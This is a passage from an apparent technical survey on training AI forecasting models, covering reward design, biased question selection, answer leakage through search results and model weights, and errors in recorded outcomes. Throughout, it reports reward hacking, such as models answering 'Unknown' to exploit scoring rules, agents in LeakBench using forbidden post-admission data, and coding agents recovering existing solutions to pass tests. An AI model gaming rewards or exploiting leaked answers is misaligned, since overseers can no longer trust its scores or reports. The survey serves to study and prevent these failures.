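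*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can miss this threshold and drift towards refusing everything. One condition is that answering every question would lose reward on average. Updates from the hard questions then make the model less likely to answer, and this spreads to easy questions because the same weights handle both. As the model answers less, its average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. Once it almost never answers, it gets almost no feedback that could reverse the drift, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model also weakens.

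Che and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on trivia and saw its refusals spread from hard questions to ones it could answer. They tracked 500 questions from a group that the model answered very accurately. Within ten updates, the median probability that it would try to answer one of them fell from 100% to below 1%, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. The refusals did not spread when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A larger model's rate of attempted answers collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

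A forecasting model might collapse in the same way if a pass earned −0.1 and most training questions were close to even. It could then pass even on an event it would correctly put at 2%. Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer and a confidence level throughout training, and filtering out low-confidence answers only when people use the model. Yes-or-no forecasters that have to state a probability already work this way, because they can express ignorance by saying 50% or giving the base rate.

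### OpenForecaster's "Unknown" answers

The clearest example of a forecasting model declining to answer comes from OpenForecaster, which names an answer and states the probability q that it is right. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards:

- accuracy alone, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- an adapted Brier score, which gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one
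- the sum of the two

The resulting models answered 207 test questions generated from articles in *The Guardian*. Training on accuracy alone left the probabilities so poor that the model would have got a better adapted Brier score by assigning 0% to every answer. Training on the adapted Brier score improved both the probabilities and the accuracy. Training on the sum of the two gave equally good Brier scores and higher accuracy.

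The model trained on the adapted Brier score alone answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, in about 40% of samples. With the accuracy term added, the rate was about 4%. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because "Unknown" is never correct and so a probability near zero is accurate.

The accuracy term may have helped by increasing the expected reward for guessing. A model that has a chance p of guessing right and reports p as its confidence earns an average of p² under the adapted Brier score and p + p² when the accuracy term is added. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns nothing in either case.

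| Chance that the guess is right | Adapted Brier score alone | With accuracy added |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When an honest guess has a 5% chance of being right, the accuracy term makes it 21 times as valuable. Without that term, the guess earns slightly less than "Unknown" 19 times out of 20 and earns 0.0975 when it is right. Its average advantage is only 0.0025, which training noise can easily hide.

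Chandak and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that the adapted Brier score discourages exploration on hard questions. Their comparison shows that the accuracy term worked but does not prove why.

### Was this reward hacking?

A model that fully maximised the adapted Brier score would not answer "Unknown" if it had any chance of guessing right. When Tan and colleagues trained models with this formula on reading and mathematics questions, accuracy was about the same as after training on correctness alone. On this view, OpenForecaster's "Unknown" answers were a failure of exploration, because the model missed reward it could have earned by guessing.

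Che and colleagues identify a possible cause of such a failure. When the stated probability is 0%, the adapted Brier score is the same for a right answer as for a wrong one. A model that has converged on 0% therefore gets no reward for finding better answers unless it also raises its confidence. The accuracy term fixes this by rewarding a right answer at any stated probability.

But "Unknown" may have raised the reward earlier in training. A guess that has chance p of being right and is given probability q earns q(2p − q) on average. If q is more than twice p, this is negative, which is worse than answering "Unknown". Before training, the model was asked which country would face a new US tariff, and it gave South Korea an 85% chance. South Korea's true chance would have had to be above 42.5% for that forecast to do better on average than "Unknown", and the answer was India. For a model this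 overconfident, answering "Unknown" can earn more than guessing, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

The 40% figure describes the trained model and does not show how it came to behave that way. Failed exploration still describes the outcome better, since honest guesses would have earned more reward. The formula's best answer was already the right one, so to fix the problem the developers only needed to strengthen the reward for finding it.

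Tan and colleagues found clearer reward hacking under the ordinary Brier score, which gives no credit for a right answer, so a model can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A model trained this way got almost no easy mathematics questions right, compared with 95% after training on correctness alone.

Another tested reward gave 1 for a right answer and subtracted twice the Brier score. An honest attempt then earns p(2p − 1) on average, where p is the chance of being right, so giving up scores better when p is below 50%. On a set of reading questions, accuracy after training with this reward was 9.6% on the hard ones and 53.0% on the easy ones, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% after training on correctness alone. The model seems to have skipped mainly the questions it found uncertain, as a person following Sempere and Lawsen's proof would. But the same reward barely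 changed accuracy on one set of mathematics questions and reduced it to almost zero on another.

### Choosing questions by their outcomes

Developers can distort a model's forecasts through their choice of which questions to keep, even if the model answers every one. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 20%, so about 200 resolve yes and 800 resolve no. If a developer keeps every yes but only a third of the noes, about 467 questions remain, 200 of which resolve yes. Keeping yeses at three times the rate of noes raises the odds of yes from 1:4 to 3:4, so the forecast that scores best on the remaining questions is 43% rather than 20%.

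A model that learns to say 43% is correct about its training set and will also appear correct on a test set built the same way. On questions not filtered by outcome, its expected Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.16 it would get by saying 20%.

Balancing a dataset has the same effect. Developers of classifiers often discard examples until each answer is equally common. If 20% of questions naturally resolve yes, balancing them multiplies the odds of yes by four, so the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 10% becomes 31%.

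Questions generated from news can have this bias even when no one filters them deliberately. Newspapers report that a school has closed but rarely that one has stayed open, so questions based on their articles tend to be about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues give an example from a dataset by Dai and colleagues, which asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Before the event, a sensible forecaster would have given this a tiny probability, but one who knows the question was generated from a news article should say yes.

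Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

Generating questions from news articles can also leave out failures. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a generator that works from their articles is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue later that year. The correct forecast would have been zero, but a model trained on questions about the remaining companies would be trained on too few such collapses.

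Popularity filters may cause a subtler version of the problem. Researchers often drop prediction market questions that attracted few forecasters, to remove trivial ones such as whether a user will lift weights today. But a question about a bank failing may attract many forecasters only once the bank is in trouble, so counting forecasters after resolution could favour questions that resolved yes. Counting them at the forecast date would avoid this.

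### Answers that follow from the fact of resolution

A question can reveal its answer just by being in a dataset of resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure of a no.

The same reasoning can reveal that an answer is no. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer uses the question for backtesting in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer must be no.

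Paleka and colleagues found such questions in two published datasets. In the dataset by Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. An example of this type is the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In the dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

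These shares are large enough to affect comparisons between models. If honest forecasts on the flawed questions would average a Brier score of 0.2, answering those questions perfectly improves the overall score by about 0.008 when they make up 3.8% of the test and by 0.02 when they make up 10%. For comparison, Turtel and colleagues' whole training run improved the score on their own test by a little over 0.02. Paleka and colleagues do not have proof that any model exploited the flaw.

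A model could learn to benefit from how questions are chosen without working out the time traveller's argument. Suppose 100 questions ask whether different events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 2% chance per year. After one year, about two have resolved yes and the other 98 are still open. A developer who collects only resolved questions gets only the two that resolved yes, so every update rewards a higher forecast. The model could then learn to give high probabilities to any event with a distant deadline, and would keep doing so when people asked it about events that were still undecided.

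### Base rates a model can learn

Learning base rates is a legitimate part of forecasting. A model that learns how rarely ministers resign in a given month has learned something useful about the world. But training gives the same reward for learning how often a particular question generator produces questions whose answer is yes, which is useless elsewhere.

To test how well answers can be predicted from a question's wording alone, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the questions without any news articles. They first balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right only half the time. DeBERTa still got over 80% right on yes-or-no questions from Dai and colleagues' dataset, and up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%.

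Some of this could be genuine knowledge, but DeBERTa did much worse on questions written by people, getting 55% right on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions. When Paleka and colleagues regenerated the four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa's accuracy on them fell to 55%. Better question writing removed some of the clues, but many remained.

### Questions written by models

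OpenForecaster's training set shows how much filtering generated questions can need. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. After further filtering, 7% of the original questions remained. Creating the set cost about $2,200. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 questions that Chandak and colleagues had edited only to remove text that gave away the answer.

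Asking for a name instead of a yes or no avoids the simplest form of news bias, but the question can still reveal that something happened. The wording of one validation question, about who will give Harvard a week to produce records for a review of its exchange visitor program, implies that somebody will. A model can learn from such questions who is likely to act, but not whether anyone will. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they included some Metaculus questions in the final training set. Their finding is consistent with this gap in what the model learns, although the different answer format could also explain it.

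Turtel and colleagues generated their 100,000 additional questions with a proprietary system, so it is hard for outsiders to check how the questions were selected. In an earlier version of their paper, a model trained with these questions and the guardrails had a Brier score of 0.195 on 3,300 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.197 for a model trained on the original 10,000 questions alone. The difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.28). The generated questions did not clearly improve forecasts on Polymarket, and any bias in them did no visible harm.

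A forecaster scored on questions it wrote itself would do best by asking about near-certainties, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. This is the same incentive that leads a forecaster to skip uncertain questions. OpenForecaster could not do this because other models wrote and selected its questions before training began. A developer could instead reward the question writer for how far the forecaster beats a simple reference forecast, so that trivial questions would earn no reward. The writer would then gain from finding questions on which the reference is unusually bad, and those might not be the questions people care about.

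### What better selection costs

If developers know how strongly they favoured one outcome, they can undo the bias by reweighting the questions. In the example with 467 questions, counting each "no" three times restores 20% as the best forecast. With questions generated from news, nobody knows the right weights, because nobody has counted the events that went unreported. If a dataset has no questions of a certain kind that resolved "no", reweighting cannot replace the missing cases.

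For each generated question, some developers add an altered copy that resolves the other way. This stops a model from earning reward by always saying yes, but Paleka and colleagues found that many of the questions were still far too specific. Pairing each yes with a no also creates an artificial base rate of 50%, even for events that almost never happen.

Writing questions before anyone knows the outcomes, as Han and colleagues did in FutureWorld, is a more reliable solution, but it mainly suits questions that resolve soon. Outcomes can still influence which questions remain if developers drop those whose answers they cannot find. For example, if a website publishes an entry only when something happens, developers may drop the questions about events that didn't happen.

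For backtesting, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if developers could have verified every possible answer by the time they collected it. This removes the time traveller's clue, but it also removes most questions with distant deadlines. A developer who collects questions a year after a model's training data ends can use only those with deadlines within that year. This period is also getting shorter, because companies now release models sooner after their training data ends and replace them faster. The safest selection rule therefore leaves few questions for training a new model to forecast several years ahead.

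## Can a model score well by finding the answer instead of forecasting it?

Every question in a backtest already has an answer, so a model can score higher by finding it than by forecasting well. The answer can reach the model through the wording of the question, through search results or through its own weights. A related shortcut is to copy other people's published forecasts.

### Why a leaked answer beats a good forecast

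Suppose the evidence available at the forecast date supports a 30% chance. Three rollouts use that evidence and forecast 30%. A fourth finds a page that reports the outcome and forecasts 100% or 0% to match. The fourth gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the others get 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. The fourth therefore beats the group's average by 0.37 or 0.07.

Luck doesn't give a rollout the steady advantage that a leaked answer does. A rollout that said 100% without evidence would gain when the event happened, but seven times in ten it would get the worst possible score. Updates from lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel, but updates from leaked answers consistently reinforce whatever the model did before finding the answer, such as using a particular search phrase or trusting a certain kind of page.

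A strictly proper score does not stop a model from finding the answer, because a model that has read the outcome is being honest when it reports near-certainty. Its forecasts would also be well calibrated. That is why Ye and colleagues' proof for AlphaBet does not cover leakage.

### Questions that contain their answers

The simplest kind of leak is a question that contains its own answer. Chandak and colleagues found this in OpenForesight, the set of news-based questions used to train OpenForecaster. They told the model that wrote the questions not to reveal the answers, but over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer word for word. One question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and it would have been worthless if the background had mentioned a coming vote on Yulia Svyrydenko.

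A second model rewrote or rejected questions that gave away the answer, which removed about 90% of these cases. A search for the exact words of the answer removed the rest. That search cannot catch hints, such as a mention of the economy minister's appointment, so the second model had to find those.

Chandak and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions edited to remove the answers made it better. They suggest that the first copy learned shortcuts. Copying names from the question, for example, would earn high rewards in training but fail on clean questions. This is the clearest evidence that leakage in training data can damage a forecasting model, although the experiment does not show which shortcut the model learned.

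A question can also ask about something that is already public. Because of late reporting, a question that appears to resolve in June may concern an announcement made in April, and an article from May could give the answer. Chandak and colleagues had another model search for the earliest date the answer to each test question was known, and they dropped questions that had resolved too early. They did not run this check on the training questions because of the cost.

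### Search engines and later information

Many developers let a model search the web but tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this date filter on resolved Metaculus questions. The researchers set the filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

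| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are imperfect. They matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, although most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

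Some pages had changed since publication. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article whose "related articles" section mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried wrong dates. One gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so a filter based on the page's own date would have missed it. A page can also reveal an answer by omitting something. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that lists no war answers a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

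El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read only the pages that leaked most and 0.242 when it read only clean pages, which was hardly better than its 0.244 with no pages. The effect on an ordinary backtest is probably much smaller, because the experiment used only questions with a known leak and showed the model the leaking pages without the clean ones.

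Leakage was less common for recent questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions that opened in 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions that opened in 2025, probably because the newer pages had had less time to change.

Even a correctly dated and unchanged page can leak later information through its position in search results. Search engines rank old pages with current software, which reflects what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those results would give a strong hint to a model asked to forecast risks in Wuhan as of 2018. Filters that inspect each page cannot remove this hint, because it comes from the ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages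 with simple word counts or older models, although the results would probably be less relevant.

### What the weights already contain

A model may remember an outcome from its original training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's knowledge is supposed to end, but they intend it as a guide for users, not a guarantee for backtests. Training on user feedback collected after that date can also teach the model later news. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. When Paleka and colleagues told this model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. This suggests that the model knew about events after its published cutoff but doesn't prove it, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting in October and the model could have guessed the date.

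The release date is a safer limit, because the weights of a released version normally do not change. AlphaBet's training questions all have forecast dates after the release of its base model. OpenForecaster's training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, the month its base model was released. That model has no official cutoff and may have memorized some of the answers. This could have wasted some of the training, but it could not have inflated the test results, because OpenForecaster's test questions came later.

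Training on forecasting questions can also store their outcomes in the model's weights. Turtel and colleagues avoided repeated passes over the data for this reason, but even a single pass can leak answers if questions overlap. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries, where the answer to the first question reveals much of the answer to the second.

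Training in chronological order prevents later events from revealing earlier ones, but by the time the model reaches a question from June, training has already rewarded it for the right answers about May. The model therefore practises short-range forecasts even if the articles it reads stop much earlier. Chandak and colleagues compared chronological with shuffled order and found no notable difference. Their questions may have overlapped too little to matter, or the model may have retained little about individual outcomes from one reward per attempt.

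### How much does a remembered answer inflate the score?

The usual check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. The study tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts. A model legitimately knows more about the period just before its cutoff, which helps with questions that resolve soon afterwards. The paper proves that it is impossible to separate this benefit from leakage using scores alone.

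They therefore planted leaks. They trained two copies of the same model on 95 million tokens (short pieces of text), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other copy got the same documents with the outcomes removed. The first copy had almost no advantage on questions with no documents in its training data. Its advantage was about 0.01 after one document per question, 0.04 after sixteen and 0.063 after sixty-four.

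A weak memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot because the Brier score squares errors. Suppose an honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, which gives a score of 0.36, where 0 is perfect. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by 75%, to 0.09. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to the outcome lowers the honest forecast's score by a fraction w(2 − w).

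The same formula implies that leakage helps most when the forecast without it would have been bad, so a model that benefits from leakage can look unusually good at predicting surprises. With sixteen or more documents per question, the formula mostly fitted the results from planted leaks. At sixty-four documents, the advantage from leakage rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth, although the formula predicted a larger gain on the hardest questions.

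Among commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5, whose advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. This drop is not an estimate of the model's average inflation. In the planted experiment, the same kind of estimate gave 0.052 when the true average was 0.024, partly because the planted documents also made forecasts about later events worse. The other models showed no significant leakage at their cutoffs, but most of these tests could detect only effects of roughly 0.05 or more.

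### Copying the crowd

A market price from before the forecast date is a shortcut but not leakage, because a real forecaster could have seen it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 265 Polymarket questions with and without the price. When the models could see it, their Brier scores were between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding the price made the scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075 for the leading commercial models and by about 0.04 for the smaller model that Afifi and colleagues trained.

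A model rewarded for copying the market price learns little that would help with questions that have no market. It also adds nothing for a user who can look up the price. Paleka and colleagues point out that comparisons with human forecasters become circular too, because the model may be repeating the humans' forecast.

Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the market price and measuring how far they improve on it. A model that only copied the price would then get no credit in a test. But in training with GRPO, this would not remove the incentive to copy. Subtracting the market's score lowers the reward of every rollout on a question by the same amount, so a rollout that copies the price still scores higher than one that makes its own, worse forecast.

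Hiding the market price during training is safer, although news articles may still quote it. An independent developer who trained models on the prices of heavily traded markets saw fast improvement on similar questions but poor results on other kinds. The developer suspects that these markets attract so much online commentary that the model learned to look up a good forecast instead of working one out. That explanation is plausible, but the developer gives no figures for the poor results.

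### How training environments keep the answer out

OpenForecaster retrieves articles from CommonCrawl News, a frozen archive of monthly snapshots of news sites, so the articles don't include edits made after a snapshot. Chandak and colleagues also left out articles from the month before each question resolved, which protects against slightly wrong dates and some late reports. Even with this gap, the articles raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points across the models they tested. However, the model is never trained with the most recent evidence.

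In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the larger archive on which AlphaBet was trained, with 18.8 million articles from the same source. The software dates each article using information embedded in the page or, if there is none, the time of the snapshot. It removes all articles dated after the forecast date before ranking the others. The developers also screened the events for leaked outcomes, stopped forecasts two days before each market closed and never showed the models market prices.

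Afifi and colleagues let their model search the live web, which offers more evidence but needs stronger filters. A blocklist excludes prediction-market sites. A second filter drops pages with late dates and deletes lines that mention later facts. Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model, then screens the remaining results. It made no mistakes on a set of labelled examples, but that test doesn't measure how often it fails on the open web.

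Such filters can introduce their own bias. If an old article wrongly suggested that a minister would resign, and an editor later added that the minister had stayed, a filter would discard the whole page. The model would not see a misleading article that a forecaster at the time would have read. Refusals can also reveal information about later events. When Claude Opus 4.5 tried to open a Wikipedia page about US–Iran negotiations, the system refused and reported that the page contained the date June 18, a week after the forecast date. A model in training could learn to use such messages as clues, though nobody has reported this.

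The independent developer who trained on market prices later built an environment with time-masked tools, which look like live tools but return only old information. Search covers a news archive and saved versions of Wikipedia, and requests for web pages go to the Wayback Machine, which stores pages as they were on past dates. Financial data stop at the forecast date.

### Do these protections work?

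The published results make large-scale leakage unlikely. In tests on *Forecast-Dojo*, twelve models with search tools had an average Brier score of 0.670 early in an event and 0.606 near the end. If answers had been easy to find in the archive, the early forecasts would have been almost as good as the late ones. The models would probably also have beaten the market, but over the whole test the market scored 0.498 and the best model scored 0.546.

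Afifi and colleagues' scores also suggest that neither model often found the answer. Their trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better), but always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. A model that often found the answer would have done far better. Occasional leaks could still affect the ranking, because the two models differ by only 0.002.

Testing on later events does not by itself show whether a model has learned to exploit an archive. AlphaBet's training and test questions used the same archive, so a trick for finding misdated articles would have worked in both. Other models also benefited from AlphaBet's articles, but that could reflect either better research or more leaks. A more useful check gave the models only the question, with no articles. AlphaBet scored 0.765 and the untrained model 0.801. That improvement of 0.035 cannot have come from leaked articles,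 and it is more than half of AlphaBet's advantage when both models read identical articles.

The developer of the time-masked tools entered a trained model in live Metaculus contests in March 2026, and it won a few hundred dollars. This suggests the model had learned something besides finding old answers. The untrained model did not compete alongside it, so the prize money does not show how much the training contributed.

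### Has a forecasting model learned to look for leaks?

No published experiment appears to have shown a forecasting model learning to seek out leaked answers during training. Chandak and colleagues' experiment with uncleaned questions came closest, but the answers were already in the text, so the model did not have to look for them. In Afifi and colleagues' training, the model went from 3.8 to 2.25 searches per rollout, largely because it stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing. This is not evidence of leak-seeking, although a model that had become better at finding leaks might also search less.

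The closest evidence comes from medicine. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to build statistical models that predict which hospital patients will die. The models were supposed to make this prediction at admission, but the data included facts recorded later, such as the length of the stay. Using these facts improves the score on past patients but can't help with a new patient, because they aren't known yet at admission.

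In September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose inputs that were not available at admission in all ten runs when no rule forbade it. When the instructions said to use only information available at admission, neither model used such inputs in any of its ten runs. A Claude model avoided them in both conditions. In August, two older models, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o, broke the rule in nine and four of ten runs respectively, although the full records of those runs no longer exist.

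A simple program with no language model, which just added whichever input most improved the score, chose the same leaking inputs. So choosing inputs by score was enough to produce the behavior, without any intention to cheat. But Bao and colleagues tested finished models and did not train them on the reward. An instruction that works on a finished model might weaken during training if breaking it kept increasing the reward.

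A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning for coding models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes agents that were supposed to repair software but could pass the tests by recovering existing solutions, for example from a copy of the finished project left on the machine. The developers used a separate "hack agent" to find such leaks and closed each one until the agent could find no more. Forecasting developers could do the same by rewarding an agent for finding the recorded outcome of each question, then removing the sources it used.

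### What live questions cost

No article or set of weights can contain the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Using questions that are still open therefore prevents most leakage, including kinds that nobody has thought to filter. But a model can still copy a market price, and some open questions are about events that have already happened but that the resolver hasn't recorded yet.

The main drawback of training on unresolved questions is delay. Afifi and colleagues' training consisted of 33 updates, each based on 64 questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast. If developers had to wait 30 days for answers before each update, the same run would take 990 days. They could collect all the forecasts at once, but later updates would then use forecasts from an earlier version of the model. Next-day questions like those in FutureWorld avoid most of the delay but give a model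 no practice at forecasting further ahead.

Developers can also save the evidence while a question is open and train on it after the question resolves. The saved pages cannot contain the answer, and many training runs can reuse them. However, the developer of the time-masked tools found that models soon stopped improving when trained on saved summaries, and that the level they reached depended on how much information the summaries contained. The collection also becomes less useful over time, because each new model may have read about the outcomes before its forecasting training begins.

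## What happens when the recorded outcome is ambiguous or wrong?

Training compares each forecast with the recorded outcome, so a strictly proper score gives the highest expected reward for reporting the probability that the resolver will record a yes. If the resolver makes mistakes, this can differ from the probability that the event will happen.

### The best forecast when records can be wrong

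Suppose an event has probability p, and the resolver records the wrong answer with probability e whether or not the event happens. A recorded yes can mean that the event happened and the record is right, or that it did not happen and the record is wrong. The probability of a recorded yes is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Suppose an event has true probability p, and its outcome is recorded wrongly with probability e whether or not it happens. Under the Brier score, the log score and every other strictly proper score, the best forecast is the probability that a yes is recorded, which is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. If p is 1% and e is 3%, the best forecast is 3.9%, almost four times the true probability, because about three quarters of the recorded yeses would be mistakes. Errors matter much less near 50%. With the same error rate, the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 40% is 40.6%.

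On questions like the 1% example, the advantage of reporting 3.9% instead of 1% under the Brier score reaches twice its standard error after about 700 questions. Some training sets contain tens of thousands of questions, so a model could learn to report the higher number, but nobody appears to have measured this in a trained forecaster.

Paleka and colleagues prove a related result for the log score. They consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and compare an honest forecaster with one who never goes below some limit or above 100% minus that limit. If the error rate in recorded outcomes is anywhere between 0% and 50%, a suitable limit improves the expected score. At an error rate of 3%, the best limits are 5.7% and 94.3%. They improve the score by only about 0.0017, while reporting the probability that the outcome will be recorded as yes would improve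 it by 0.0029.

The Brier score and the log score differ in how severely they penalize a confident, correct forecast when the outcome is recorded wrongly. The table gives the scores for an event that did not happen.

| Forecast | Brier score, correct record | Brier score, wrong record | Log score, correct record | Log score, wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
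| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

Training depends on the differences between rollouts' scores. When a near-certain no is wrongly recorded as a yes, a rollout that forecast 1% beats one that forecast 0.1% by only 0.018 under the Brier score. When an uncertain question is recorded as a yes, a rollout that forecast 60% beats one that forecast 40% by 0.20. Under the log score, the two differences are 2.30 and 0.41. A wrong record on a near-certain question therefore has less than a tenth of the effect of an ordinary record under the Brier score, but almost six times the effect under the log score.

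### When missing evidence counts as a no

Many mistakes are false noes, because resolvers often record a no when they find no evidence that an event happened. If a resolver misses a share m of the events that happened and never records a false yes, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting p(1 − m). If m is 20%, the best report is 40% for a forecaster who believes 50%, and 80% for one who is certain the event will happen.

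Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe when it is reasonable to treat a lack of reports as evidence that an event did not happen. If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it has not. It is much weaker evidence for a question about whether the US Treasury will add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The language models that resolved this question got it wrong because they found no search results and concluded that nothing had happened.

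*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives more examples. Three language models received the same search results and had to answer yes or no. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,699.99. It had, but all three models answered no because their search results contained only old forecasts.

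If events the resolver misses are recorded as not having happened, a model trained on those records could learn to predict publicity as well as the events themselves. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance of happening. Every newspaper would report the first, but the resolver would miss the second 40% of the time when it happened. The forecasts with the best expected scores would be 50% and 30%, and they would differ only because search engines cover one subject better than the other.

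### Cancelling ambiguous questions

Platforms cancel some questions that have no clear answer, and developers can drop them from training. This is harmless if, among questions that the forecaster cannot tell apart, those that would have resolved yes are as likely to be kept as those that would have resolved no. Otherwise, dropping the cancelled questions gives one outcome more weight than the other in training.

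Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a permanent peace agreement. There is a 20% chance of a permanent agreement, a 30% chance of an interim one and a 50% chance of neither. Under a strict reading of the rules, an interim agreement counts as a no, so the honest forecast is 20%. If the resolver instead cancels the question after an interim agreement, the answer is yes in 20 of every 70 cases that are scored, so the forecast that scores best on average is 29%.

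Some questions are cancelled for reasons almost unrelated to their answers. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions had no answer because a US government shutdown stopped the data from being collected. The shutdown would have done this whatever the figures were, so dropping the question should not favour yes or no.

The decision to cancel a question must not depend on the forecast. Suppose a developer tries to remove bad records by dropping every question whose recorded outcome differs from the forecast by more than 90 percentage points. If a model's best estimate is 85%, reporting it gives an expected Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better). Reporting 95% gives a score of 0.0025 if the event happens, and the developer drops the question if it doesn't. The rule would therefore train the model to be overconfident.

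### How often automatic resolvers make mistakes

Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve 1,499 questions by searching the web. When their answers differed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 supplied a fourth. An expert then checked 100 of the questions and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction, and the other two were questions that the system should have cancelled.

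The table compares this with other measurements. Kota reports the test by Chainlink Labs, whose parent network supplies outside data to blockchains.

| Resolver or grader | What it was tested on | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity search, cited by Paleka and colleagues | Generated questions | 1–5% |
| Bosse and colleagues' agents | 100 generated questions | 4.9% (estimate; 95% interval 1.6–9.8%) |
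| Chainlink Labs' single model | 1,660 Polymarket questions | 10.7% overall; 0.3% on sports, 15.7% on politics |
| Kota's three models, voting | 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi | 16.6% |
| OpenForecaster's graders | Matching short answers to the recorded ones | At most 5% |

Kota's models were limited to ten search results per question, which is probably part of why they did worse than Bosse and colleagues' agents. Bosse and colleagues had also removed questions that seemed hard to resolve. The market tests count any disagreement with the platform as an error, although the platform may sometimes be wrong.

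An average error rate can hide large differences between subjects. Kota's vote was wrong on 7% of sports questions but on 42% of the 50 questions about companies. If errors on company questions were equally common in both directions, the forecast that scores best for an event with a 95% chance would be 57%.

### Disputed rulings on Polymarket

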